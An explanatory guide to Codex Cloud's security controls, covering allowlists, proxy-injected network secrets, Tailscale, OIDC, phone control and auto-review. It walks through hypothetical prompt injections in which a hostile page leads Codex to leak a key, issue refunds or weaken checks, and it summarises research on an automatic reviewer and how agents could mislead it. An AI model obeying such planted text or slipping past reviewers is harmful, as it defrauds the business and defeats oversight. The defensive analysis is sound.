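Suppose Omar chooses the package-manager preset and adds `api.payments.example`, the address of the shop's payment provider. Codex then tries to install a library that downloads an extra file from a site that isn't on the list, so the installation fails. Omar has to find the blocked domain and decide whether to add it. OpenAI warned users of the earlier service that this might take trial and error. After a few failures he may be tempted to allow everything, which would fix the installation but also remove the limit for every later task.

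Prepared environments should make a short allowlist more practical. In its article on the sandbox for laptops, OpenAI notes that cutting off the network blocks legitimate downloads as well as uploads of stolen data. In Codex Cloud, the published environment already contains most of the libraries when a task starts, so many tasks will need to download very little.

An allowlist covers whole domains, though. If Omar adds github.com to get one library, tasks can read hostile text posted anywhere on the site, as they could in the earlier service, and may also be able to send data there. The earlier service could block the request types that normally send or change data, but CodeReport Global doesn't mention an equivalent in the new one.

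Ruth can narrow these choices for everyone through the account's Agent Security settings, which presumably also apply to personal environments such as Helen's. CodeReport Global says the settings can restrict access but doesn't list them, so Ruth would do well to test the limit by trying to exceed it in her own personal environment.

In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out Lockdown Mode, which restricts ChatGPT's connections to outside services for people who handle sensitive data. It doesn't affect network access in Codex, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026). A company that has turned it on still has to set Codex's limits separately.

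### Environment variables and network secrets

Omar has to add the payment provider's domain to the allowlist so that requests can reach its servers. He also has to supply a valid key, because the provider will reject any request without one. The provider's settings determine what the key permits, which could range from only creating test payments to refunding real customers.

He can store the key as an environment variable or as a network secret. Programs, including any command Codex runs, can read an environment variable directly, so Codex could print the key, copy it into a file or put it in a request. Environment variables suit settings that don't need to be secret, such as the name of the test database.

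A network secret holds a credential that programs send to a particular service over HTTPS. The program gets a placeholder, and a proxy replaces it with the real value in outgoing requests. OpenAI recommends a similar arrangement to users of its Agents API, a separate product for building agents into other software. With that API, one key stays inside the agent's environment, where code written by the agent can read it. OpenAI limits the damage this could cause by giving the key a single permission, to connect environments.

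A secret in Omar's personal vault works only for his own tasks, unlike a shared secret. If Codex prepares the environment with a key from that vault, the payment tests may pass for Omar but fail for Helen, whose tasks don't get the key. Omar could share a key that only creates test payments, or Helen could add her own. Separate keys are more work, but Omar can cancel one without interrupting everyone else. Either option is better than sharing the shop's production key for convenience, which CodeReport Global advises against.

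### One request through the proxy

Suppose Omar stores the provider's test key as a shared network secret named `PAYMENTS_KEY` and allows its use with `api.payments.example`. In Helen's gift-card task, Codex writes and runs a test that buys a gift card.

1. The test looks up `PAYMENTS_KEY` and gets a placeholder, say `placeholder-7f3a`.
2. It puts the placeholder where the key would normally go and sends the request to `https://api.payments.example` on port 443. Ports are numbered channels that let one computer offer several services, and 443 is the standard one for HTTPS.
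3. The proxy receives the request and checks the destination. The domain is on the allowlist, and Omar has permitted the secret for it.
4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.
5. The provider accepts the key, creates a test payment and replies. The test gets its answer without ever having held the key.

Only one line of the request changes on the way:

```
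From the test:     Authorization: Bearer placeholder-7f3a
To the provider:   Authorization: Bearer [the real key]
```

"Bearer" marks a key that works for whoever presents it, which is why a stolen copy would be so useful.

The replacement is difficult because HTTPS normally encrypts a request between the program and the service. A proxy in between can usually tell where the request is going, but it can't read or change the key inside. CodeReport Global doesn't explain how OpenAI solves this. *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026), from Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, describes how the company does it for its own sandboxes. Cloudflare creates a separate certificate authority, which certifies the identity of websites, for each sandbox. Programs in the sandbox trust this authority by default, so the proxy can pose as the payment provider,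 decrypt the request, add the credential and encrypt everything again for the real provider. Each authority's own private key stays in a separate process.

OpenAI probably does something similar. If so, the proxy can read whatever a task sends through it this way, and a program that accepts only the provider's own certificate will fail to connect. Unlike OpenAI's setup, Cloudflare's doesn't need a placeholder, because programs can send a request with no credential and the proxy attaches one.

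### Credentials that a placeholder can't replace

OpenAI documents the substitution only for HTTPS on port 443. The shop's PostgreSQL database uses its own login protocol, so if a test sent the placeholder as a password, the database would reject it. Omar would have to supply the real password as an environment variable, which the agent can read, so he should create a database account that can access only test data. An internal website that uses HTTPS on another port, such as 8443, has the same problem.

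Some services never receive the secret itself. Amazon's cloud service, for example, normally requires a program to calculate a signature from its secret key and send only the signature. A program that used a placeholder as the key would produce the wrong signature, and the proxy would find no placeholder in the request to replace. Such services need a different method unless OpenAI handles them specially.

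Other services accept a long-lasting key and return a temporary token for later requests. The proxy hides the key, but the program and the agent can both read the token in the reply. To prevent this, the proxy would have to alter replies as well as requests.

### A hostile page in the gift-card task

While working on Helen's gift cards, Codex opens a library's documentation on a permitted package site. An attacker has added a "final installation step" to the page, a command that sends the value of `PAYMENTS_KEY` to `setup-check.example`. Suppose Codex mistakes this for a genuine instruction and runs it.

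The attack fails because the proxy blocks requests to `setup-check.example`, which isn't on the allowlist, and because Codex has only the placeholder. Even if Omar had allowed every domain, the attacker would have received only the placeholder, which they couldn't use. This assumes that the proxy inserts the real key only in requests to the payment provider. CodeReport Global describes a network secret as a credential for a specific service, which suggests that the assumption is right.

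| How Omar stored the key | Tasks can reach only listed domains | Tasks can reach every domain |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | The proxy blocks the request | The attacker gets the key |
| Network secret | The proxy blocks the request | The attacker gets a placeholder |

A variable is less safe than a network secret, even with a short allowlist. An attacker could tell Codex to post the key somewhere the list permits, such as a public comment on GitHub. With a network secret, the comment would contain only the placeholder.

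The hostile text still reaches the model in all these cases. Help Net Security likewise notes that Lockdown Mode blocks the final stage of an attack but doesn't stop an injection from influencing the model's behaviour or the accuracy of its answers. The attacker could instead have told Codex to weaken a security check in the gift-card code. Nothing leaves the machine in that attack, so neither the allowlist nor the placeholder would stop it, and someone would have to spot the change in the diff.

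### Misusing a permitted service

Now suppose the page contains an instruction to refund the shop's last fifty payments, and Codex follows it. The requests go to `api.payments.example`, which is on the allowlist. Codex sends the placeholder and the proxy inserts the key, as it did for the gift-card test, so the attacker can use the key without seeing it. The provider receives fifty properly authenticated requests and has no obvious reason to refuse them.

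The shop loses money if the refunds are made with the production key, whereas refunds made with a test key aren't real and waste perhaps an hour of Helen's time. The proxy hides both keys equally well, so the shop's protection depends on what the provider lets each key do. Omar should use the key with the fewest permissions that still lets the tests pass, and set a refund limit if the provider offers one.

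An attacker can also steal data through a permitted service. The hostile page might include a key for the attacker's own account with the same payment provider, and tell Codex to copy the shop's code into the description of a payment there. A check that looks only at the domain would let the request through. Lockdown Mode doesn't cover Codex, but OpenAI's advice about it is relevant. According to Help Net Security's summary, letting ChatGPT write to a trusted app is risky if many people can see the results, or if administrators can't verify who can. By the same reasoning, letting Codex read one private GitHub repository is much safer than letting it post anywhere on GitHub.

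A proxy could apply finer rules. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes one that runs the customer's code on each request and can log, change or cancel the request. With such a proxy, the shop could allow new test payments and refuse all refunds. CodeReport Global describes no rules this detailed in Codex Cloud, only rules about destinations.

OpenAI also relies partly on the model's training. In its article on the laptop sandbox, OpenAI explains that the sandbox limits what commands can access, while training helps the model use that access as the user intends. Relying on training seems reasonable for preventing ordinary mistakes, but it is weaker against prompt injection, because an attacker who has fooled the model has already got past the training.

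### Private networks through Tailscale

Many of a company's systems have no public address. The shop might have a stock service that only its own computers can reach. Codex Cloud can connect to such systems through Tailscale, which links chosen computers into a private network wherever they are. Tailscale was the only service of this kind that Codex Cloud supported at launch. According to Tailscale's post of 6 October 2026, *Codex Cloud shipped with Tailscale support. Nobody told us*, OpenAI built the connection from Tailscale's ordinary features without telling Tailscale.

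To connect the shop's environment, Omar creates an authentication key in Tailscale and pastes it into the environment's virtual private network (VPN) settings. OpenAI's instructions require the key to be reusable, because each new task's machine uses it to join the network separately. The key must also be ephemeral, so that Tailscale removes each machine from the network after it goes offline. Otherwise, machines from finished tasks would accumulate in the shop's list of devices.

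Losing a reusable key is riskier than losing a single-use one, because anyone who copied it could add their own machines until it expired or Omar revoked it. Tailscale recommends keeping an expiry date on keys for agents. Someone then has to replace the key before it expires, or new tasks won't be able to reach the stock service.

Tailscale also recommends giving the key a tag, such as `tag:codex`, so that every task's machine joins the network under that tag and the shop can write access rules for it. Without a tag, the machines have the same access as whoever created the key. Omar can probably reach more of the network than most colleagues, and if he created an untagged key, Helen's gift-card task could reach everything he can.

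The tag limits Codex's access only if the shop writes rules for it. Under Tailscale's default rules, every device can connect to every other, and Tailscale warns that Codex "could reach nearly everything" on a customer's network. The shop could instead label the test version of its stock service and allow machines tagged `tag:codex` to reach only that. This matters because internal systems often have weak passwords or none, on the assumption that only colleagues can connect. Without this limit, a malicious web page could trick Codex into searching the payroll system. On the Premium and Enterprise plans, Tailscale can also log which machines connected to each other.

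Several kinds of traffic didn't work when Tailscale published its post:

| Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|
| HTTP and HTTPS | UDP (common in video calls) and ICMP (used by network tests such as "ping") |
| Other connections over TCP, the method most databases use, if they go through the proxy | Connections from the private network into a task's machine |
| Private IPv4 addresses, and names that lead to them | Tailscale's own device names (MagicDNS), and internal names that need a separate directory (split DNS) |
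| | SSH, including Tailscale's version |

The restriction on names will probably be the first problem people run into. If Helen's colleagues normally reach the stock service by its Tailscale name, their tests will fail in Codex Cloud until Omar replaces it with an IP address or a name that ordinary DNS can resolve. The SSH access to task machines that OpenAI had added by December appears to be a separate route.

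Punto Informatico reports that Codex Cloud can use Tailscale to reach private databases. A PostgreSQL connection has to pass through the proxy using HTTP CONNECT, which standard PostgreSQL programs don't support, so the start skill would probably need to launch a small forwarding program first.

### Temporary credentials through OpenID Connect

Suppose the shop keeps its product photos in Amazon's cloud storage, and Helen wants Codex to test how they appear on gift cards. The traditional approach is to create a long-lasting key at Amazon and copy it to wherever the program runs. GitHub's *About security hardening with OpenID Connect* describes an alternative in which the program requests a short-lived credential directly from the cloud provider.

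OpenID Connect, or OIDC, is a standard way for one service to confirm an identity to another. Codex Cloud can use it to obtain temporary credentials that expire by themselves, according to Punto Informatico. The Italian report doesn't go through the steps, but Cognition does for its own coding agent, Devin, and the general method is the same:

1. The agent's service gives each session a short-lived identity token, a signed statement of which organisation, session and user it belongs to.
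2. The session presents this token to the cloud provider.
3. The provider checks the signature against the service's public information and compares the details with rules that the company has set.
4. If they match, the provider issues a temporary credential for the permitted resources.

The company's rules determine how much protection this gives. Devin's tokens contain enough detail for a company to admit its whole organisation or only particular sessions or users. If Codex's tokens identified only the organisation, Amazon couldn't distinguish a task in Omar's shared environment from one in Helen's personal environment, and a rule meant for the shop's shared environment would admit every cloud task in the account. Omar should find out what the tokens contain before he writes the rule.

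A temporary credential has roughly the opposite strengths to a network secret. The agent can probably read it, because programs on the task's machine need it to sign their requests, but a stolen copy soon stops working. Expiry protects much less against misuse during the task. Cognition refreshes Devin's identity token for as long as a session lasts, so a session that runs all night can keep obtaining new credentials. If a hostile page contains instructions for Codex to delete the shop's photos, a read-only rule will help far more than a short expiry.

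Many services also don't support OIDC, as Cloudflare points out, and the payment provider may well be one of them. Omar could easily end up using OIDC for Amazon, a network secret for payments and a readable environment variable for the database password.

### Claude Code's cloud environments

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has cloud environments with very similar controls. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes environment variables and network secrets, which sessions can use without reading their values. If a user hasn't set anything up, sessions run in an environment named "Default" with "Limited" network access, which lets them reach package registries and other domains on Anthropic's allowlist. This resembles Codex Cloud's package-manager preset. Owners create an organisation's shared environments, and the environments that members create are personal. Companies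 can also host environments themselves, which may be a simpler way to reach private systems than adding an outside machine to the company's network.

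## Running and steering tasks from a laptop, phone or browser

Helen can start a cloud task on her laptop, close the laptop, and keep directing Codex from her phone. The task runs on one of OpenAI's computers, and her devices only display and control it, so she can switch between them without transferring anything. With the Remote Control feature, she can also use her phone to direct Codex running on her laptop, but then the laptop has to stay on.

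### One task on three devices

Suppose customers complain that the shop's "Pay" button disappears when they enter a discount code. At five o'clock Helen opens the desktop app, chooses the shop's environment and asks Codex to fix the bug, then shuts her laptop and goes home.

On the train, Helen opens the ChatGPT app on her phone. Codex has found the cause and is about to move the discount field to its own page. That would work, but she thinks an extra page will put customers off, so she tells Codex to keep everything on one page. The next morning she opens the same task in a browser on an office computer, reads the diff, asks for one more test and opens a pull request.

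Her message from the train took a few seconds and may have prevented a night's work on a design she would have rejected. When OpenAI brought Codex to phones in May 2026, it likewise wrote that a quick check-in can prevent rework.

Any of these devices can start or continue a cloud task, but they differ in what they can do with environments:

| | Desktop app | Web browser | iPhone | Android phone |
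|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start and continue cloud tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Create and edit environments | Yes | Yes | Since about December 2026 | Not announced |
| Publish environments | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Not announced |

IT之家 reports that users can create or edit environments on an iPhone but mentions saving the configuration only on the desktop, so it is unclear whether users can also save it from an iPhone. OpenAI's help page doesn't list the terminal among the places where people can start or continue cloud tasks.

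### Remote Control

OpenAI released a preview of controlling Codex from a phone in May, more than four months before the new Codex Cloud. To set it up, a user updated the phone and Mac apps and scanned a QR code on the Mac with the phone, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Brings Codex Remote Access to ChatGPT Mobile App* (2026). The phone then showed the chats and projects open on the Mac. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Codex coding app to mobile* describes the phone as an intermediary, since the coding happens elsewhere. According to OpenAI's forum notice *Now in preview*, the coding ran on the user's laptop, Mac mini or "devbox", a separate machine for development work.

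The phone reaches that machine through a relay, so the machine doesn't have to be directly exposed to the public internet. Files and credentials stay there, but the phone receives screenshots, terminal output, diffs, test results and approval requests. A password that appears in the terminal output would presumably reach the phone too.

| | Cloud task | Remote Control |
|---|---|---|
| Where Codex runs | OpenAI's computers | The user's own computer or a company machine |
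| If that user's laptop closes | The task continues | The task continues only if it is running on another machine |
| Files and credentials | Those in the environment, plus any from the user's vault | Those on the machine Codex is using |
| Access needed | Cloud access | Remote access enabled on the machine, and sometimes the organisation's permission |

The two are easy to confuse because both appear in the ChatGPT app. If Helen had started the discount-code task locally, closing her laptop at five o'clock would have put it to sleep, and she could not have steered the task from the train.

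A careless instruction can also do more damage through Remote Control than in a cloud task. If Helen tells Codex to "delete the old sample files" on her laptop, it might delete the only copy, whereas in a cloud task it works on that task's copy. According to MacRumors, Codex can use the computer's files, apps and browser for requests from a phone, and OpenAI tells people to pair only devices they own and trust.

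A middle option is a company machine that stays on. In May OpenAI also made "Remote SSH", which lets Codex connect to development machines that a company manages, generally available. According to FutureFive's *OpenAI adds Codex to ChatGPT mobile app in preview* (2026), authorised phones can reach those machines through the same relay. Helen could then close her laptop without using OpenAI's computers, but the company would have to maintain the machine.

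### Moving between the terminal and the cloud

A task started in the terminal normally runs on the developer's own computer. Since June, developers have been able to continue it in the desktop app with one command, `/app`. *Codex CLI v0.138* (Vaughan, 2026) suggests using it when the agent has built up a large diff in the terminal and the developer wants to inspect the changes file by file. Before `/app`, developers had to copy the conversation's identifier and resume it by hand.

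The command changes which app the developer sees the work in, but it doesn't help someone who has spent an hour with Codex in the terminal and now wants to close the laptop. The morning after VeitB's announcement, the forum user TheTraveler asked OpenAI to integrate the terminal, Codex Cloud and the mobile app seamlessly "rather than handing off" work between them.

That was one person's request, but others have wanted something similar. A forum thread about using the terminal version remotely from a phone had 31 replies and more than 50,000 views, while OpenAI's notice about the mobile preview had about 1,300. View counts don't show what readers wanted, and some may just have been looking for instructions.

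For now, Helen could commit her unfinished work, push it to a branch and start a cloud task from that branch. This should bring the code across but wouldn't include the conversation, so she would have to explain again what she and Codex had already tried.

### A browser inside the cloud machine

On 2 December OpenAI announced that Codex could use a browser and a desktop inside its cloud machine. Until then, Codex could run the shop's tests there but couldn't click through the shop as a customer would. This matters for the missing button, because an automated test may pass if the button is still in the page's code, even though another element now covers it.

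With a browser, Codex can reproduce a reported bug, change the code and check again, as Punto Informatico describes. For example, if a checkout button disappears when a customer enters a discount code, Codex can open the page, enter a discount code and see the button disappear. It can then edit the source code and repeat the same steps to check that the button stays. Desktop control lets Codex do the same with programs that don't run in a browser.

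Codex still only finds problems on the pages it opens. It might test the discount code at laptop width but not at phone width. The environment's network rules presumably apply to the browser too, so if the checkout loads its payment form from a domain Omar hasn't allowed, the form may stay blank in Codex's test even though it works for customers.

Helen may not have this feature yet. IlSoftware.it reports that the browser and desktop aren't available in every cloud task, and names Plus, Pro and Business as the plans for the new features. IT之家 and Punto Informatico mention those plans only when describing the default environment, which needs no repository. The shop has an Enterprise account, so Ruth would have to check whether it includes the feature.

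IT之家 describes the rest of the update as improvements made over the preceding weeks. One of them, SSH access, may help people who prefer to stay in their usual code editor, since they can connect it to the cloud machine and work on the files there. Remote SSH does the reverse, connecting Codex to a company's machine.

### Faster connections and heavier use

OpenAI also reported a 40% cut in Codex Cloud's connection time, which applies to the initial connection, according to IT之家. Helen would save about a second when she opened the discount-code task, which might then run for hours.

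Tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. In the launch week in September, an active cloud conversation used on average 0.8 times as many tokens per day as a local one. By December it used 3.7 times as many, according to Punto Informatico, which concludes that cloud conversations now involve much more work than local ones.

They certainly process more text. But the figure is a ratio, so even if Codex worked no differently, it would also rise if people used fewer tokens locally, for instance because they had moved their longest jobs to the cloud. Many people were probably also trying small tasks during the launch week to see what the new version could do.

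Punto Informatico calls both figures averages but does not specify whether they are means or medians. If the token figure compares means, a few very large overnight tasks could account for much of the rise. If it compares medians, the typical cloud task's token use has risen relative to that of the typical local task.

Higher token use is not evidence of better results in either case. Codex would use many tokens if it spent all night rerunning a test that failed because nobody had started the database. A better measure would compare how often developers accepted Codex's changes in the cloud and locally, on tasks of similar difficulty.

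### Charges and usage limits

Token use affects the bill, even though there is no separate charge for the machine. How much a task uses depends partly on the model, the task's difficulty, the tools Codex uses and where the task runs. OpenAI warns that a long-running task can use substantially more than a short request.

On many plans, Codex shares a usage allowance with ChatGPT Work (which handles longer research and documents), ChatGPT for Excel and Workspace Agents, so an overnight coding task could leave less for a spreadsheet the next morning. Some Enterprise customers instead pay in dollars for the tokens they use.

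When a user reaches a usage limit on a plan with an included allowance or credits, Codex can finish the current "turn" (the work that follows from one instruction), subject to fair-use limits. After that, the user may be able to buy credits, upgrade, use a saved reset or wait. For Enterprise customers who pay by the token, what happens can depend on the organisation's budget and each user's limit.

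So Codex might finish the first version of Helen's fix overnight but then be unable to act on her corrections in the morning. OpenAI doesn't say whether a message sent while Codex is still working, like hers from the train, counts as part of the current turn.

She could also track the cost more easily at her desk. On supported credit-based plans, the desktop app shows how many credits each Codex conversation has used. OpenAI doesn't mention this display on phones, so someone who keeps asking for improvements from the train may not notice how much they are spending.

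### What Helen can check from her phone

According to MacRumors, Remote Control sends information such as screenshots, diffs and test results to a phone, which is enough for many decisions. Helen probably sees much the same for a cloud task, because VeitB wrote that OpenAI was bringing the desktop app's familiar experience to mobile. But she may not be able to review a diff properly on a phone.

She can realistically read Codex's latest message, look at a screenshot and check a change of a few lines. That was enough for her instruction about the discount field, which depended on what she wanted for customers, not on the details of the code. FutureFive gives a similar example from OpenAI, in which Codex asks the user to choose between two approaches during a long reorganisation of code.

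If the private preview link works on her phone, she can also try the checkout herself. A phone may even be the better device for testing this bug, since many customers presumably shop on one. She would quickly notice if the button was still missing, but not if Codex had fixed it by removing the check that stops people from using a discount code twice.

To find that mistake, she would need to read the diff carefully and know which parts of the shop depend on the code. If the change covers fifteen files, she will probably scroll through them on a phone without comparing them. A message that all tests passed doesn't help much unless she also checks which tests ran and whether Codex changed any of them. Axios' *OpenAI brings codex to your phone* (2026) warns that approving an agent's work on a small screen while doing something else could lead to more errors. The article offers no measurements,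 but the concern is reasonable.

Some files are awkward to edit from a phone. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, was using Codex Remote when he wanted to edit a credentials file without sending its contents through the language model. He had Codex build a small web app that let him view and edit the files directly. Most people working from a phone won't go to that trouble, and they may be tempted to paste the password into the chat instead.

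Omar should be even more cautious about editing the shared environment from his iPhone. A poor instruction from Helen affects her own task, and she can correct it in the morning before anyone merges the code. If Omar adds the wrong domain or credential and the change is published, every new task his colleagues start will have it. He may be able to make the edit in a minute, but he would probably need a computer to inspect the prepared files and test the result.

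If Helen isn't sure about a change while she's on the train, she can tell Codex to leave it on a branch and write down what it couldn't test. She can then read the diff at her desk before opening the pull request.

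## Permissions granted in advance and approvals during a task

Codex could work on Helen's missing "Pay" button all evening because Omar had already set most of its permissions. On her laptop, with the default settings, Codex would have stopped to ask before downloading a library or contacting the payment provider. In the cloud, it can do both without asking if Omar has allowed those domains. OpenAI also offers auto-review, where a separate automatic reviewer answers these questions instead of the user, but documents this mainly for Codex on a user's own computer.

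### What an environment settles

When Omar publishes the environment, he chooses the repositories, installed software, domains and credentials for every task that starts from it. Codex then uses them as the work requires, and nobody has to approve starting the database or reading the pricing code.

Helen can tell Codex to do less than Omar has allowed. In CodeReport Global's sample request for a library update, for example, the user tells Codex not to change deployment settings or access production systems. Codex will probably comply, but nothing enforces the instruction. If Omar has left a production key in the environment, Codex could still use it by mistake, or because a hostile web page has misled it. CodeReport Global recommends building access limits into the design instead of relying on the prompt alone.

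Codex may still ask before using tools from connected apps, which link it to outside services such as an issue tracker. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of May 2026 Codex could ask before using an app's tool that declared side effects, and it always asked if the tool was labeled "destructive", even if the tool was also labeled "read-only". This protection depended on accurate labels, so a tool that deleted records without declaring it might have run without Codex asking.

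These checks probably apply in the cloud too. In October, OpenAI let administrators choose which roles could use each plugin (a package that can include apps). It said the apps' action settings and approval requirements would still apply, but didn't mention cloud tasks specifically.

If the payment provider offers an app with a refund tool labelled "destructive", Codex would have to ask Helen before refunding a customer through the app. But it could write a short script that sends the refund request straight to `api.payments.example` with the key Omar attached to the environment, and the proxy would let the request through. An approval rule on the app therefore protects the shop only if that key doesn't allow the same action.

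An approval request can also arrive when nobody is there to answer it. If Codex needs Helen's permission at two in the morning to close a ticket in the issue tracker, the task may well wait until she wakes up. She can reduce the risk of delay by telling Codex to leave changes in connected apps until everything else is done.

### Which approval settings apply in the cloud

On a user's computer, a sandbox determines what Codex's commands can do, and an approval policy determines when Codex has to ask first. By default, Codex can edit files and run commands in the project folder, but it asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network.

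In a glossary from June 2026, OpenAI listed approval policies, approval requests and automatic reviews under the desktop app, the terminal and code editors, but not under the cloud. It listed domain allowlists under the cloud only. For the shop, the difference would look roughly like this:

| Action | On Helen's laptop, with default settings | In a task from Omar's environment |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the checkout code | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
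| Download a library from a site Omar has allowed | Asks Helen | Goes ahead |
| Contact a site that isn't on Omar's allowlist | Asks Helen | The proxy blocks it |
| Change files outside the project's folder | Asks Helen | Apparently goes ahead, on the task's own machine |
| Delete a record with an app's "destructive" tool | Asks Helen | Probably asks Helen |

The laptop and the cloud differ most in how they handle sites that nobody has approved. On the laptop, Codex can ask for an exception and Helen can grant it. In the cloud, the request fails, and as far as OpenAI's help page shows, she can't approve it from the train. Someone has to change the environment. This is less convenient, but the proxy blocks requests to unapproved sites however plausible they look, whereas a tired person might approve one from an attacker.

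The glossary is older than the September release, so parts of it may be out of date. In November, OpenAI told users to turn on auto-review by choosing "Approve for me" from a menu in the desktop app. People can start cloud tasks from the same app, but OpenAI's help page doesn't specify whether the menu affects those tasks.

It's also unclear which approval prompts apply to the browser and desktop that cloud tasks gained in December. On a user's own computer, Codex needs approval to open a new website in its browser or to control another app. A cloud machine contains no personal email or banking app, so Codex has less reason to ask, unless someone has logged in to a real account in the browser.

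### How auto-review works

Auto-review replaces the person who answers an approval request, but it doesn't change which actions need approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a guide from May 2026, calls it a "reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Suppose Helen is running Codex on her laptop with auto-review on. Codex tries to download a tool for testing web pages, and the sandbox blocks the network. If Codex then requests approval for the download, auto-review answers the request instead of Helen.

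1. Codex requests approval to run the download command outside the sandbox.
2. The software sends this request to a separate reviewer instead of to Helen. The reviewer is also a Codex agent, but its only job is to judge the request.
3. The reviewer reads the exact command and a shortened record of the task, typically with Helen's messages, Codex's visible updates, and the relevant commands and their output. It doesn't see Codex's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing context without changing anything, although it rarely does.
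4. It assesses how risky the command is and whether Helen has authorised it. It can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions if the policy allows them. A high-risk action also needs sufficient authorisation from Helen, and the policy rules out critical-risk actions altogether.
5. If the reviewer approves the command, the download runs and Codex continues.
6. If it refuses, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result through a workaround. Codex can then try a materially safer way, such as a testing tool that is already installed, or stop and ask Helen.

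If the reviewer fails or times out, the command doesn't run. Codex receives a note that a timeout alone doesn't prove the command unsafe.

In the version that OpenAI described in May, a turn ended after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Without this limit, Codex could keep submitting slightly different requests until one was approved.

If the reviewer refuses an action, Helen can use the command `/approve` in the terminal to allow one retry of that exact action. The reviewer sees her approval but can still refuse. Some requests, including those to control another app on her computer, go directly to Helen instead of the reviewer.

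OpenAI has a separate reviewer judge Codex's requests instead of letting Codex judge its own. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Training optimises the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval rule as an obstacle. The reviewer has a separate job, so it doesn't have the same incentive, and OpenAI can test and improve it independently.

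Auto-review would probably add little to a typical cloud task, even if OpenAI offers it there. It examines only actions that would otherwise need approval, and Omar's settings already permit most of what a cloud task does. For example, when the hostile page misled Codex into refunding fifty payments, those settings permitted the requests, so auto-review would not have examined them.

### The end of the "untrusted" policy

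As late as May 2026, people who wanted more approval prompts on their own computers could choose a policy called "untrusted". Under this policy, Codex ran commands it recognised as safe for reading without asking, but asked before running any that could change something. OpenAI has since withdrawn the policy. If a user's settings still include it, a current version of Codex may show an error and fail to start. This is annoying, but safer than ignoring the setting while the user still expects to be asked.

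OpenAI suggests these settings as a restrictive alternative:

```
sandbox_mode = "read-only"
approval_policy = "on-request"
```

The suggested settings don't exactly replace "untrusted". Users could combine "untrusted" with permission to edit the project, so that Codex changed code freely but asked before running risky commands. With the suggested settings, it also has to ask before making edits. Users who find this tedious can return to the default, but Codex will then run commands inside the project's folder without asking.

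Companies need to check both their centrally managed settings and those on each laptop, since either may still refer to the old policy. OpenAI describes the change for the terminal, the desktop app and the VS Code extension, but mentions no equivalent for cloud tasks.

### How reliable are people and automatic reviewers?

Approval prompts protect users only if people read them and understand what they're approving. Trębacz and colleagues name three ways frequent prompts reduce security: people remove the sandbox altogether by switching to "Full Access", write rules that allow far too much, or approve commands they don't fully understand.

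They have some evidence for the rules from Codex use inside OpenAI, where they found that a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with `python`. Such a rule permits almost anything, because Python can run any program Codex writes. One settings file always allowed a command that starts a second Codex with no sandbox and no approvals. These users presumably understood the risks better than most of OpenAI's customers.

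But Trębacz and colleagues don't report how often people accept prompts, how long they spend on each one, or how many harmful requests they approve. Their figures are about the automatic reviewer:

| What OpenAI tested | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the reviewer approves requests that users had approved | A sample of OpenAI's own Codex use from March 2026 | 99.1% approved |
| Whether it refuses overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers or irreversible changes | Synthetic cases | 90.3% refused |
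| Whether it refuses actions caused by prompt injection, limited to running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data | Synthetic cases | 99.3% refused |
| The same, with destructive deletions and data tampering included | Synthetic cases | 90.2% refused |
| Whether it would refuse at least one action in a harmful sequence | The hard part of a test called MonitoringBench | 96.1% of sequences caught |

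The 99.1% figure measures how often the reviewer approved actions that users had already approved. It is good evidence that auto-review rarely blocks actions that users would approve, but it doesn't measure the reviewer's accuracy, because a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. Agreeing with a user who had approved an action without reading it would also count as a success. The other four results address whether auto-review catches harmful actions.

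Those results are less reassuring for overeager actions than for most prompt injection. If 10,000 approval requests included ten overeager actions that would do real damage, then at the measured rate the reviewer would stop about nine and let one run. OpenAI created the test cases because its records contained too few dangerous actions to test on, so these figures don't measure how often real ones occur.

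The drop from 99.3% to 90.2% may look worse than it is. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer let the additional cases through mostly because they weren't serious enough to refuse, and that researchers often agreed.

A comparison with people would be more useful than any of these percentages. Letting the reviewer handle the ten overeager actions makes Helen safer if she would have caught seven of them, but not if she would have caught all ten. OpenAI didn't publish results for people judging the same cases, so the tests don't show whether the reviewer is better or worse than the person it replaces.

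Auto-review saves people a great deal of time. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Without auto-review, a person would have had to answer 720 requests instead of three. The authors warn that the proportions depend on the kind of work and how the sandbox is set up.

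The reviewer in these tests ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to reason only briefly, and OpenAI may since have moved it to a newer model. On 31 August, OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.4 from Codex for people signed in with ChatGPT accounts. More powerful models did better in OpenAI's tests at spotting risks and working out what the user wanted, so the current reviewer could be more accurate than the one tested.

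A better model wouldn't remove every weakness. Human and automated testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. They also warn that an agent hiding its aims could write a request that looked harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which auto-review doesn't cover. The second risk matters more for a company that relies on advance permissions, because they widen the area in which Codex can act without review.

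### One decision for 1,200 tasks

Suppose 12 developers at the shop each start 5 tasks a day from the shared environment for 20 working days. That makes 1,200 tasks, all under one decision by Omar. If each task would otherwise have produced three routine questions, the developers would have had to answer 3,600 questions, or 15 per developer per day. At 20 seconds a question, they would have spent 20 hours answering. The tasks could easily have spent longer than that waiting, because a single unanswered question can hold up a task all night.

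Omar can spend an afternoon on his decision. He can find out what each payment key permits, try the environment with the weakest one, and ask a colleague to check for mistakes. Nobody does this for a prompt that appears while they're fixing a button. Trębacz and colleagues' `python` rules are also advance permissions, but people wrote them to get rid of prompts. If an organisation is going to give standing permission anyway, it's better for someone to do it deliberately.

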